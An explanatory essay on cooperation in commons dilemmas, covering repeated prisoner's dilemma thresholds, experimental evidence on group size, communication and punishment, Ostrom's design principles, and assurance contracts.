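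The 90% rule is close to what Isaac, Walker and Thomas found in an experiment published in 1984. Students at the University of Arizona played ten rounds in groups of four or ten, and each token they kept was worth one cent. When a token in the pot returned 0.3 cents to each member, contributions fell from 43% of the tokens in the first round to 17% in the last, an average fall of about 10% a round. When it returned 0.75 cents, contributions started at 60% and were still at 57% in the last round. So contributions need not collapse when giving loses a player little enough money, even though a selfish player would still give nothing.

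Conditional cooperation may not be the only reason contributions fall. In Gächter and colleagues' eight games, the students cooperated less in later games although they hadn't learned what anyone else had done, so they can't have been reacting to other people's defections. They may have come to understand the game better, or just become less generous as they thought more.

### Do people maximise only their own gain?

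At least 28% of players cooperated in each of the eight prisoner's dilemmas, though nobody would have if they had all understood the game and cared only about their own money. Only 25% of the students and 17% of the workers who played all eight games defected every time, and some of these may have been conditional cooperators who expected the other player to defect.

However, not everyone who cooperated was being generous. More than 30% of those who played all eight games cooperated at least once when temptation was high but defected in an otherwise identical game when it was low, which is hard to explain except as a mistake or a change of mind. Among the workers who played a single game, expectations of their partner depended mainly on which choice was labeled "A", which suggests that many weren't thinking hard about the payoffs. Their cooperation rates were between 47% and 64%, not far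 from the 50% expected from coin tosses.

Mistakes can't explain all of the cooperation. The workers who played one game still cooperated more when there was more to gain from cooperating. In an experiment published in 1982, Dawes and Orbell gave some people five minutes to think about a similar dilemma and others 24 hours, and 36% of each group cooperated. In 1988, Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes reported that 37.5% of people gave when the benefit went to others in their own room, but only 19.6% gave when it went to a similar group in another room, although the payoffs had the same structure. People who were merely confused about the payoffs would have had no reason to favour their own room.

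Hardin's premise that each herder maximises his own gain is therefore wrong about many people. But conditional cooperators can also overgraze the pasture if they expect their neighbours to, or if each tries to keep slightly more cattle than the average.

Most of these experiments involved small sums. Gächter and colleagues cite studies that got similar results with higher stakes, but those were also laboratory and online games. Students are also an unusual group. They cooperated in 3.0 of the eight games on average, compared with 3.9 for the online workers, and other studies have found that older people tend to cooperate more. However, 39 of the 160 online workers dropped out before the end, which weakens their results.

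Small stakes probably distort the results about fear the most. In the eight games, a lone cooperator at worst earned 20 units when he could have had 200, and he lost none of his own money. A herder who sells half his cattle while his neighbours keep theirs may be unable to feed his family, so he could well be more afraid of being the only one to cooperate than a player in these games.

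## When the same parties meet again

Most of the experiments that tried to separate greed from fear had people play a single game with a stranger. But herders who share a pasture, fishing crews and neighbouring states usually meet again. Repetition lets people reward or punish each other's earlier choices, even though the payoffs in each round stay the same.

### How the future can pay for cooperation

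Suppose Ann and Ben play their prisoner's dilemma over and over, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let *w* be the weight Ann puts on the next round, so that a payoff of 1 in that round is worth *w* to her now, and a payoff of 1 in the round after is worth *w*². The weight is low if she is impatient or if the relationship may soon end. If she is perfectly patient but each round has a 20% chance of being the last, *w* is 0.8.

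Ben cooperates until somebody defects, and then defects forever. Game theorists call this strategy *grim trigger*. If Ann always cooperates with him, she gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total. If she defects, she gets 5 now and at most 1 in each later round, worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*),

which simplifies to *w* ≥ 0.5. For any prisoner's dilemma, the condition is

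*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

This is the *equilibrium threshold*, above which two grim-trigger players are in a Nash equilibrium. It is fairly low for Ann and Ben, since a weight of 0.5 is enough even if they expect to play only two rounds on average.

The herders whose animals are each worth 120 − *G* need more patience. If five of them keep 12 animals apiece, each earns 720 a year. One who cheats does best with 36 animals, which bring him 1,296 before the others retaliate and everyone's earnings fall to 400. The threshold is therefore 576/896, or 0.64. It would be 0.53 with two herders, 0.77 with eleven and 0.97 with 119.

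### Why fear comes back

The equilibrium threshold doesn't include *S*, the payoff from cooperating with a defector, because the calculation assumes that Ann knows Ben is playing grim trigger, so she never has to worry about cooperating alone. Blonski and Spagnolo point out in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* that standard models of collusion between firms ignore what a player gets when someone cheats him.

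This payoff matters if Ann isn't sure that Ben will play grim trigger. The table shows what she earns over the whole series when each of them either plays grim trigger or always defects. The last column shows how sure she must be that Ben will play grim trigger before she does better by playing it too.

| Weight *w* | Both grim | Only Ann grim | Only Ben grim | Both always defect | Confidence Ann needs |
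|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.55 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 12 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 9 | 14 | 10 | 6% |

Once the weight is above 0.5, the choice between these two strategies is a stag hunt. Fear is 1 in every row, because a grim-trigger player who meets a defector loses 1 in the first round and then defects too. The rows differ in how much Ann gains if Ben turns out to be trustworthy.

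Cooperation is the safer bet against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy when

*w* ≥ (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*)/(*T* − *S*).

This *safety threshold* is 0.6 for Ann and Ben. Between 0.5 and 0.6 they can sustain cooperation, but starting it with a partner they know nothing about is a poor gamble for each. The numerator is greed plus fear, so a worse outcome for a lone cooperator raises the safety threshold but does not change the equilibrium threshold. If *S* were −15, for example, the safety threshold would be 0.9.

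### How well the thresholds predict behaviour

*Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) derived the safety threshold from axioms and found that it predicted play well in an experiment. A later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. In the repeated games, the experimenters set the weight by ending each series at random, with a probability the players knew. Most participants played many series, usually with a new partner each time.

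By the seventh series, 49% of people cooperated in the first round when cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it couldn't. They cooperated 56% of the time when the weight was above the safety threshold and 16% when it was below. When the weight was between the two thresholds, people cooperated about as rarely as in games played once. In one experiment, where the weight was 0.75 and the payoffs were equivalent to setting Ann's *S* at −15, very few people tried cooperating even though it was an equilibrium.

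Meeting the safety threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only when a player needed far less than 50% confidence that the other would cooperate, and even then some people defected. The threshold is better for predicting where cooperation will fail than where it will succeed.

The chance of meeting again affects cooperation more as people gain experience. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90% increased cooperation from 49% to 62% in people's first series, and from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth. People were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with a new partner if their last one had started by cooperating, as we would expect if they were learning how far to trust the other participants.

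Three strategies accounted for most of what players did: always defecting, grim trigger, and tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Their motives seem to have been mostly strategic. People who gave more money to a stranger in a separate game were no more likely to cooperate in repeated games where cooperation could be an equilibrium. In an experiment by Reuben and Suetens, players could make their choice depend on whether the round was the last. They defected more in the last round, and few cooperated in it even when they learned that the other player had cooperated. Many therefore weren't the conditional cooperators found in one-shot games, who return cooperation without expecting a future reward.

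### The folk theorem

Many strategies besides grim trigger can sustain cooperation, and repeated play can also lead to many other results. According to the *folk theorem*, if players are patient enough, they can sustain almost any pattern of average payoffs that the game allows, as long as each gets more than he could guarantee himself. Ann and Ben can each guarantee 1 a round by always defecting, so almost any pair of average payoffs that the game allows can be an equilibrium result if both get more than 1.

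This includes some very unfair arrangements. Suppose Ben cooperates in every round, while Ann alternates between cooperating and defecting. She averages 4 and he averages 1.5. If both would respond to any departure from this pattern by defecting forever, neither gains by departing when the weight is at least 0.85. Ben accepts the arrangement because he would get only 1 per round if both defected.

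Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, however patient the players are. If Ben will defect whatever Ann does, she loses 1 every time she cooperates. The folk theorem therefore shows that patient people can cooperate, but gives no reason to expect that they will. Economists have often assumed that firms in a repeated game will settle on an equilibrium that none of them could improve on without hurting another. Dal Bó and Fréchette reject this assumption, because many of their participants kept defecting when a better equilibrium was available.

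### Cooperation that depends on how many others cooperate

In *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, Axelrod (1981) modelled a population whose members play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, so Ann can stop cooperating with Ben and still cooperate with everybody else. In *The Possibility of Cooperation*, Taylor also studied games that all the members of a group play together, where a player who stops cooperating hurts those who cooperated as well as those who didn't. He considered players who cooperate as long as enough others did so in the previous round.

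In the four-player public-goods game, each player has 20 a round and either contributes it all or keeps it. Suppose each contributes only as long as all three others do. A defector gets 44 instead of 32 for one round, and then everyone gets 20 in each later round. Contributing is an equilibrium if players give the next round's payoff at least 12/24, or 0.5, of the weight they give the current one's.

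Now suppose each player keeps contributing as long as at least two others do. If one of the four stops, the other three carry on, and he gets 44 in every round. He has no reason to contribute again, however patient he is. The remaining three get 24 each, and if the weight is at least 0.75, none of them gains by stopping too, because a second defection would end the cooperation.

Cooperation by part of a group can therefore last, but everyone would rather be among those who don't contribute. The players are in something like a game of chicken, in which each may refuse to contribute in the hope that three others will. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this difficulty in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*. People cooperated less in groups of four where any two cooperators were enough than in pairs where both players had to cooperate.

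Russell Hardin's *Collective Action* (1982) puts more weight on ties between particular people. He argued that large groups often consist of overlapping small ones, whose members have other dealings with each other. A herder who overgrazes may then lose his neighbour's help at harvest, even though nobody can keep him off the grass. Reciprocity between pairs can support a commons this way only if its users can withhold something from each other besides restraint on the commons itself.

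### Why larger groups need more trust

Suppose each of the four players in the public-goods game knows nothing about the others, and thinks each is equally likely to play grim trigger or always keep his money. Contributing costs him 12 in the first round. It brings him an extra 12 in every later round, but only if all three others are playing grim trigger, which has a probability of one in eight. He should contribute only if

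*w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 8,

so the safety threshold is 8/9, or 0.89, although the equilibrium threshold is only 0.5. In a two-person game with the same greed, fear and gain from mutual cooperation, the safety threshold would be 0.67.

Boczoń and colleagues tested this with students at the University of Pittsburgh, who played series in which each round had a one in four chance of being the last. Players earned $20 each if everyone cooperated and $11 each if everyone defected. Within a round, defecting always earned a player $9 more than cooperating, and a cooperator got only $2 if anyone else defected. At these payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile if a player is at least 33% sure that a single partner will cooperate, or 69% sure of each of three partners. After 15 series of practice, 50.3% of people in pairs cooperated in the first round, but only 3.5% of those in groups of four did. All four players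 cooperated in one of the 1,145 rounds of the four-person game.

When the researchers reduced the cost of cooperating from $9 to $1, the confidence needed in groups of four fell to 33%, the same as in the original pairs. Cooperation in the first round was 79% in the groups and 50% in the pairs, but after that it was similar, at 41% and 45%. People were more willing to try cooperating when it cost little, even though the attempt often failed.

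If fear stops groups of four from cooperating, talking should help, and it did. When Boczoń and colleagues let the players chat freely before a series in the $9 game, first-round cooperation in groups of four rose from close to zero to 95%. But the chat had no lasting effect when the researchers lowered the weight to 0.5, the equilibrium threshold for these payoffs. A promise can reassure people who want to cooperate, but it helps little if they would gain nothing by keeping it. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, likewise found that neither threshold predicted cooperation well once players could talk, and proposed a different one.

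In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) kept the equilibrium threshold the same in groups of two to nine. Each series lasted a minute on average, and players could change their choice at any moment. Cooperation averaged 57% in pairs and fell steadily to 13% in groups of nine. Groups of four or more hardly ever reached full cooperation.

These results don't fit the safety threshold exactly. The software updated choices every tenth of a second, and the chance that a series would last until the next update was high enough to meet the threshold in every group. But people can't react that fast. If they take two seconds, the weight on the next move falls to about 0.967, which meets the threshold for groups of four but not for groups of six or nine.

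Martínez-Martínez and Normann gave some groups a slider that let players who were afraid to cooperate fully start with a small amount and add more as others responded. These groups cooperated much less than the groups that had to choose all or nothing, because too few people were willing to raise their level first.

### Hidden defectors and honest mistakes

Reciprocity requires people to know what others did. In groups of more than two, Martínez-Martínez and Normann showed players how many people had defected but not who. Users of a real commons may not even know the number. When fish are scarce, a crew can't easily tell whether someone overfished or the water was too cold. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of models, Wolitzky (2022) emphasises that cooperation in large populations depends on what people know, how they interact, and which rewards and punishments they can use.

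People who see only a noisy total must sometimes punish when nobody has cheated. If the crews always excused a bad year as bad luck, any of them could overfish and blame the weather. Dal Bó and Fréchette explain that players may therefore have to stop cooperating after a bad result, even when they all understand it was probably an accident.

Under grim trigger, one mistake ends cooperation for good, and a large group can expect that mistake much sooner. Suppose each herder has a 1% chance each year of letting an extra animal onto the pasture by mistake, and all of them play grim trigger. Two herders can expect to cooperate for about 50 years before the first mistake, but fifty herders can expect one within two or three years. Tit for tat is more forgiving, but after a single mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting. Their average payoff falls from 3 a round to 2.5 until another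 mistake interrupts the pattern.

Players in the laboratory adapt to this. In an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. Many players waited for two or three defections before they retaliated, or went back to cooperating after a while. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that such lenient or forgiving strategies made up about 74% of play in that experiment, compared with 47% when choices went through unaltered. But leniency can be exploited, since someone who knows that others will overlook one defection can defect once without being punished. A group that could identify the offender and punish him alone could be strict without giving up cooperation altogether.

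### When repetition doesn't help

If Ann and Ben know that they will play exactly five rounds, cooperation can unravel from the end. Nothing they do in the fifth round can affect a later one, so both defect in it. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the fourth, and so on back to the first. Real players rarely reason this far, and they often cooperate early on but stop near the end. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, found that people cooperated less when they knew the number of rounds than when the end was uncertain, although the games were equally long on average.

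Slow detection weakens the threat of retaliation. If Ben takes *k* rounds to notice that Ann is defecting, she gets 5 in each of them before her payoff falls to 1. She then has reason to cooperate only if

*w*^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = 0.5.

If each round is a year and *w* is 0.9, Ben's threat works only if he notices within six years.

Retaliation cannot deter a defection that wins an irreversible prize and ends the game. With a weight of 0.9, permanent cooperation is worth 30 to Ann, so she will take any prize worth more. A smaller prize can also end cooperation if Ben might take it first and leave her with nothing. Suppose the prize is worth 20, and each has an even chance of getting it if both try. Ann will then keep cooperating only if she is more than 50% sure that Ben will hold back too. Some people see AI development as a race for a prize of this kind.

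## Rules, sanctions and guarantees

A fine hurts only the herder who cheats, whereas retaliating by overgrazing also hurts the neighbours who kept their word. Hardin wanted remedies like the fine, which he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". He wrote that a bank robber treats the bank as a commons, and that nobody tries to stop him just by appealing to his sense of responsibility. Such coercion may take the form of a charge where a ban would be too strict. A parking meter, for example, lets a shopper stay as long as he likes if he pays.

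Hardin thought people easily forget why they need rules. In Leominster, Massachusetts, for example, the mayor and city council covered the downtown parking meters with bags and offered free parking during the Christmas shopping season, when spaces were hardest to find.

### What a fine, a tax or a fence changes

Suppose a court fines Ann or Ben an amount *f* for defecting, whatever the other did. Ann's greed falls from 2 to 2 − *f*, and her fear from 1 to 1 − *f*. With a fine of 1.5, greed is 0.5 and fear is −0.5, so the game becomes chicken. With a fine of 3, both are negative and cooperating is the dominant strategy for both players. Each then gets 3 and nobody pays the fine. If the court catches only one defector in ten, the fine must be above 20 to make cooperation dominant.

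A tax equal to the neighbours' loss can discourage harmful grazing without stopping the rest. If an extra animal is worth 1 to its owner and does damage of 3, shared equally among ten herders, the owner gains 0.7 and his neighbours lose 2.7. With a tax of 2.7, he loses 2, the same as the group. If the damage is only 0.5, his neighbours lose 0.45. A tax of 0.45 still leaves him 0.5 better off, so he adds the animal, and the group gains 0.5.

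Herders may oppose even a well-designed tax. Without one, the five herders whose animals are worth 120 − *G* each keep 20 animals apiece and earn 400 each. A tax of 48 per animal reduces each herd to the ideal 12 but leaves each herder only 144 after tax. He gains from the tax only if the money comes back to him. If the village pays him a fixed 576 a year, however many animals he keeps, he ends up with 720. A quota of 12 animals each would achieve the same result without moving any money, but someone would still have to count the animals.

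Dividing the pasture into five fenced plots would also work, because each owner would then bear all the damage from his own animals. He would keep 12 and earn 720, less the cost of his fence. If the fence costs him more than 320 a year, he would be better off with the overgrazed common.

In an encyclopedia entry for Econlib, Hardin illustrates the case for private property with satellite photographs from 1974 that showed a dark patch of 390 square miles in northern Africa. The patch was a fenced ranch with plenty of grass. Nomads' herds had devastated the land outside. The owners had divided the ranch into five sections and grazed one each year, so each section had four years to recover. The example shows that limits on grazing can save a pasture. It is weaker evidence for private ownership, since a village with exclusive rights could have used the same rotation.

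Hardin admitted that private property and inheritance were unjust, but thought injustice "preferable to total ruin". That argument works only if ruin is the alternative. Air and flowing water are hard to fence, so he recommended laws or taxes against pollution. To reduce crowding in national parks, he considered selling the parks, auctioning entry, admitting people on merit, holding a lottery and making visitors queue. He found all of these options objectionable but insisted that society had to choose one.

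### Who pays for enforcement?

Hardin says little about how people who cannot cooperate to save their pasture would cooperate to make and enforce a rule. Enforcement is also a public good, since everyone benefits when a cheat stops, including those who did nothing to stop him. Economists call this the *second-order free-rider problem*.

In the four-player public-goods game, suppose three players contribute and the fourth keeps his money. If a threatened fine makes him contribute, the other three gain 8 each. If enforcing the fine costs 10, none of them will pay for it alone, although together they would gain 24. If it costs 5, each would pay for it if nobody else would, but would rather somebody else did.

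The second-order problem is often easier to solve than the original one. Contributing costs a player 12 in every round, while he pays for enforcement only when someone breaks the rule, which may be rare if everyone believes the threat of punishment. But someone must first make that threat believable, and the group may also need to punish those who fail to punish, a problem that could repeat without end.

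Voting avoids part of the difficulty, as it does with taxes. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes defended the state on similar grounds in *Leviathan* (1651). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that if a ruler's power will apply either to everyone or to no one, each person does better if it applies to everyone. People may still fight over who the ruler should be. Herders may agree that they need a limit but disagree about what it should be. A man with 40 animals will want every herd cut by the same percentage, while a man with five will want the same quota for all.

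The political scientist Beryl Crowe raised further doubts in 1969, in an article that Hardin later reprinted. Crowe thought Americans no longer shared enough values to agree on coercion, and that a state could not keep coercing a determined minority of about 10 percent. Crowe also argued that even when a public outcry leads to a new regulatory agency, most people soon lose interest, and the industry it regulates gradually takes it over. Hardin had already asked who would watch the watchers. He called keeping them honest "the great challenge facing us now", but did not explain how to do it.

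### Commons that lasted

Many groups have solved these problems without a state or a private owner. English villages limited the number of animals each member could graze, and some Swiss pastures have lasted even longer under similar rules. The anthropologist Robert Netting studied Törbel, a village of about 600 people whose residents had set up an association in 1483 to regulate their high pastures, forests and waste land. A 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. Neighbours could easily check this because they could see a family's hay and the cows in its barn. The official who fined rule-breakers kept half of each fine, so he had a selfish reason to do a job that benefited everyone.

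The villagers owned their meadows and gardens privately but kept common pastures higher up, where grass was thin and the yield varied from place to place.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared Törbel with other long-lived commons in *Governing the Commons* (1990), work for which she shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Her cases included Japanese mountain villages and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. She had hoped to find particular rules that led to success, but the rules differed too much from place to place. She instead proposed eight "design principles" that the lasting systems shared. One is that penalties start small, to allow for honest mistakes, and increase for repeat offenders.

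Some groups organise their work so that enforcing the rules takes little effort. Farmers in one Peruvian irrigation system water a whole section of fields before moving on to the next, so everyone can see if somebody takes water out of turn.

Governments have sometimes destroyed local rules for sharing a resource while trying to protect it. Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, describes how many developing countries nationalised land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Local rules lost their legal force, but governments lacked the money and staff to enforce new ones, so the resources were in practice open to all. A study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal found that farmers with crude dams of mud, rock and timber got better harvests than farmers served by modern concrete works run by national agencies.

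### How well do the design principles hold up?

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies published after Ostrom's book. They rated each study from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. They also coded 77 individual cases, splitting three of the principles in two. The table shows how many cases succeeded when each condition was present and when it was absent. Many cases lacked information about some conditions, so the totals differ.

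| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules on use suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Users benefit in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Most users can help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
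| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties start small and increase | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Local bodies work within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every condition was more common among the successes. The difference was especially large for monitors who answer to the users, which fits the conclusion in the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* that insiders monitor better than outsiders.

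These figures don't show how much a struggling village would gain by adopting the principles. Researchers chose which cases to write about, and an author who admires a system may describe its rules more favourably. Cox and colleagues left a case's outcome blank when its author was ambiguous about it, so the table omits partial successes. The condition of a resource can also affect which rules people adopt. One study of 95 village forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when their forests were already in trouble.

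Some critics think the principles are too rigid. In the Sahel, groups of herders have overlapping grazing areas and negotiate access as they need it, which suits the unpredictable rain. In a district of Zimbabwe, people who shared water preferred to spend time reaching agreement rather than impose penalties. Neither the pasture nor the water is open access, since outsiders can't use either freely.

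Which principles matter most also depends on the resource. In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and Perez-Ibara (2016) compared 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Limits on who could use the resource mattered more for mobile resources, such as fish, while monitoring mattered more for stationary ones. Rules that suited local conditions and a fair balance between what users put in and took out were important in all three types of system.

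### Commons that collapsed, and Hardin's revision

The review also included many failures. At Chilika Lake in India, outsiders began competing with the traditional fishing communities for access in the 1990s. The conflict turned violent in 1999, and four people were shot. In Nepal, villagers at one forest hired and supervised two guards. At another forest, local authorities paid the guards and villagers had no part in supervising them. People were cutting too much wood there by the end of the study.

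The collapse of Newfoundland's cod, which Distillations links to Hardin's essay, shows that government control can fail too. Canada took control of fishing out to 200 miles in 1977 and set catch limits, so the cod were no longer under open access when they collapsed. But Canada's scientists overestimated the stock, and the limits were too high. In 1992 the government closed the fishery, and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs.

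In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) conceded that, judging by his critics, his "weightiest mistake" in 1968 was leaving out the word "unmanaged". He said that a managed commons might work or fail, but that overuse would inevitably ruin an unmanaged one. He had already used the phrase "unmanaged commons" in the title of a 1994 article.

This was a major concession, because he had written in 1968 that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all" without considering that the users might limit that freedom themselves. He still described the choice as one between "socialism" and "the privatism of free enterprise". Carpenter (1998), in *Sustainability and Common-pool Resources*, notes that prescriptions for avoiding the tragedy have usually involved only two institutions, private property and government regulation. Törbel doesn't fit either well, because the villagers owned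 their cows privately and the pasture jointly, and made the rules themselves.

Hardin's revised claim also risks becoming true by definition. His Econlib entry discusses the Hutterites, a religious community in North America whose members contribute what they can and take what they need. Their colonies look unmanaged, but Hardin says shame restrains members until a colony approaches 150 people. If shame counts as management, it is hard to think of a lasting commons that would count as unmanaged.

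Hardin's basic argument about the pasture still holds. People who keep the gain from using a resource but share the damage will overuse it unless something limits their use. But he underestimated how often users could provide that limit themselves. He was also partly right about group size, since shame probably works better among people who know each other. However, irrigation systems with many thousands of users have lasted by dividing into small groups that send representatives to larger ones.

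### Talking and fining in the laboratory

Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this with experiments in which people could talk, fine each other or do both. Groups of eight shared a resource much like the herders' pasture. Each person had 10 or 25 tokens. A token was worth 5 cents if kept out of the resource and 23 − *X*/4 cents if put in, where *X* was the total number of tokens the group put in.

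The group did best with 36 tokens in the resource, each earning 14 cents. But the Nash equilibrium was 64 tokens, eight from each person, each earning 7 cents. At that point the group would get about 40% of the greatest possible gain over leaving the resource alone.

Ostrom reports that, without any talking, the groups with 10 tokens each got 37% of the possible gain, close to the prediction. Those with 25 tokens each got −3%, so they would have earned slightly more if nobody had touched the resource.

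The researchers then let some groups meet face to face before each round. Nothing enforced their agreements, and members could see only the group's total afterwards, not who had cheated. Groups whose members had 10 tokens each now got almost 100% of the possible gain, and people broke their agreements in only 19 of 368 decisions. The table shows the results with 25 tokens each, when cheating was more tempting.

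| What the groups could do | Share of possible gain | After the cost of fining |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | −3% |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 62% |
| Fine each other | 39% | No improvement |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% | 69% |
| Choose their own fines and limits | 93% | About 90% |

To fine someone, a person had to pay between 5 and 20 cents, and the person fined lost between 10 and 80. A selfish person would never have paid in the last round, or in earlier rounds if he reasoned backwards from it. People paid anyway, and often fined so much that they used up what the group had gained. Some of those fined then took "blind revenge" on people who had held back, whom they suspected of fining them.

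The last row covers only the four of six groups that agreed on a limit and a set of fines. The other two got 56%. The groups that agreed may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the fines. Still, people in those four groups exceeded their limit in just 4% of their decisions, even though no outsider enforced it.

Fining people without letting them talk was much less successful. Someone who is fined can tell that his neighbours are annoyed, but without an agreement he may not know how much they expect him to take. The covenants gave people a shared limit and a way to enforce it.

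### When people pay to punish

Fehr and Gächter (2000) studied punishment in a public-goods game with the same payoffs as the four-player game. After every round, players could see what each of the others had given and pay to reduce that person's earnings. When players met new partners each round, they contributed on average about a fifth of their money without punishment and nearly three fifths with it. In groups that stayed together, punishment raised contributions from under two fifths to more than four fifths.

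People punished low contributors even when they would not play with them again, so they weren't just trying to get better behaviour from their partners. They acted out of anger, and so did the enforcement that selfish players would have left to someone else.

Higher contributions don't necessarily make a group richer, because both the punisher and the person punished lose money. Gächter, Renner and Sefton found in 2008 that groups with punishment earned less than groups without it over 10 rounds, but more over 50. Once people expected punishment, they rarely needed to use it.

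The results also depend heavily on whom people punish. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game in 16 cities around the world. In some of them, people often punished those who had given at least as much as they had themselves, which the researchers called *antisocial punishment*. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18.0 of 20 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. Antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law was weak and people disapproved less of acts such as tax evasion. Revenge probably explains part of this punishment. In another experiment, Nikiforakis let people punish whoever had punished them, and participants became less willing to punish free riders.

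These results support agreed rules more than private retaliation. In an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, people chose in each of 30 rounds between a group with sanctions and one without. About a third chose the group with sanctions at first, but more than 90% did by the end, and they contributed nearly everything they could. Hardin's "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" is therefore realistic, at least on this small scale, although people may need to see it working before they agree to it.

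A weakly enforced rule from outside can be worse than no rule. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis had villagers in Colombia play a game in which they chose how long to spend gathering wood in a shared forest. In five villages, the players could talk to each other. In five others, the researchers set a limit and gave each player a one in 16 chance of being inspected. Players under the limit took more wood than those who could talk. At that rate of inspection, a fine would have to be 16 times the gain from cheating to deter a selfish player. The official rule may also have made people feel less responsible for restraining themselves.

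### Pledges that bind only if others join

An *assurance contract* is a pledge that takes effect only if enough other people make it too. Suppose ten householders want a footbridge that is worth 30 to each of them and costs 200. Each agrees to pay 20 if all ten sign, and nobody pays anything otherwise. A householder can sign without risking his money on a bridge that never gets built. He can't free ride by refusing to sign, because the bridge won't be built without his signature.

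But signing makes a difference only if all nine others sign. If two householders don't sign because they assume the plan will fail, neither can rescue it by changing his mind alone.

In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a solution, the *dominant assurance contract*. An entrepreneur offers to build the bridge if all ten householders sign a contract to pay 21 each. If anyone refuses, the entrepreneur pays 2 to each person who signed.

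| The other nine | He signs | He refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All sign | 9 | 0 |
| At least one refuses | 2 | 0 |

Signing is now each householder's dominant strategy, so all ten sign. The entrepreneur collects 210, spends 200 and never has to pay the bonus.

The scheme works less well if the entrepreneur misjudges what people want. A householder who values the bridge at only 15 would lose 6 by signing if everyone else did. If he refuses, there is no bridge and the entrepreneur owes the other nine 18. Requiring only eight signatures, at 25 each, would prevent one person from blocking the project. The bonus would still give people a reason to sign if too few others will, but two householders could use the bridge for free. They would gain 30 each while those who pay would gain 5, so everyone would prefer to be one of the two who don't pay.

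Bonuses seem to help in practice. In a crowdfunding experiment, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) found that offering bonuses payable if a campaign failed could raise the success rate by half or more.

Treaties can work like assurance contracts, and so could pledges by AI companies to slow down if their rivals do. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect only after at least 55 countries had joined, including industrialized countries that produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It reached that threshold without the United States, which could benefit from the others' cuts without making its own. Canada joined but withdrew in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target, and faced no penalty. A threshold can assure countries that others will join, but a treaty also needs some way to make them keep their promises.

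### Matching the remedy to the obstacle

A guarantee alone leaves a true prisoner's dilemma unsolved. The table shows how different remedies would affect Ann if they applied equally to Ben.

| Remedy | *T*, *R*, *P*, *S* | Greed | Fear | Ann's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | Defecting is dominant |
| Refund of 1 for a lone cooperator | 5, 3, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | Cooperating never pays more |
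| Fine of 3 for exploiting a cooperator | 2, 3, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | She cooperates if more than 50% sure of Ben |
| Both the refund and that fine | 2, 3, 1, 1 | −1 | 0 | Cooperating never pays less |
| Fine of 3 for any defection | 2, 3, −2, 0 | −1 | −2 | Cooperating is dominant |

The refund removes Ann's fear, but she still gains 2 by exploiting Ben. This fits the experiments in which a money-back guarantee did no better than the ordinary rules. A court-enforced contract that binds both players once both have signed would work, because neither could defect after the other had committed. They would get 3 each if both signed and 1 each otherwise.

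Verification changes Ann's confidence in Ben, not her payoffs. If inspections raise her confidence that he will cooperate from 40% to 60%, she will cooperate under the fine for exploiting a cooperator. Without any fine, she would still defect. Inspections also provide the evidence needed to impose a fine fairly.

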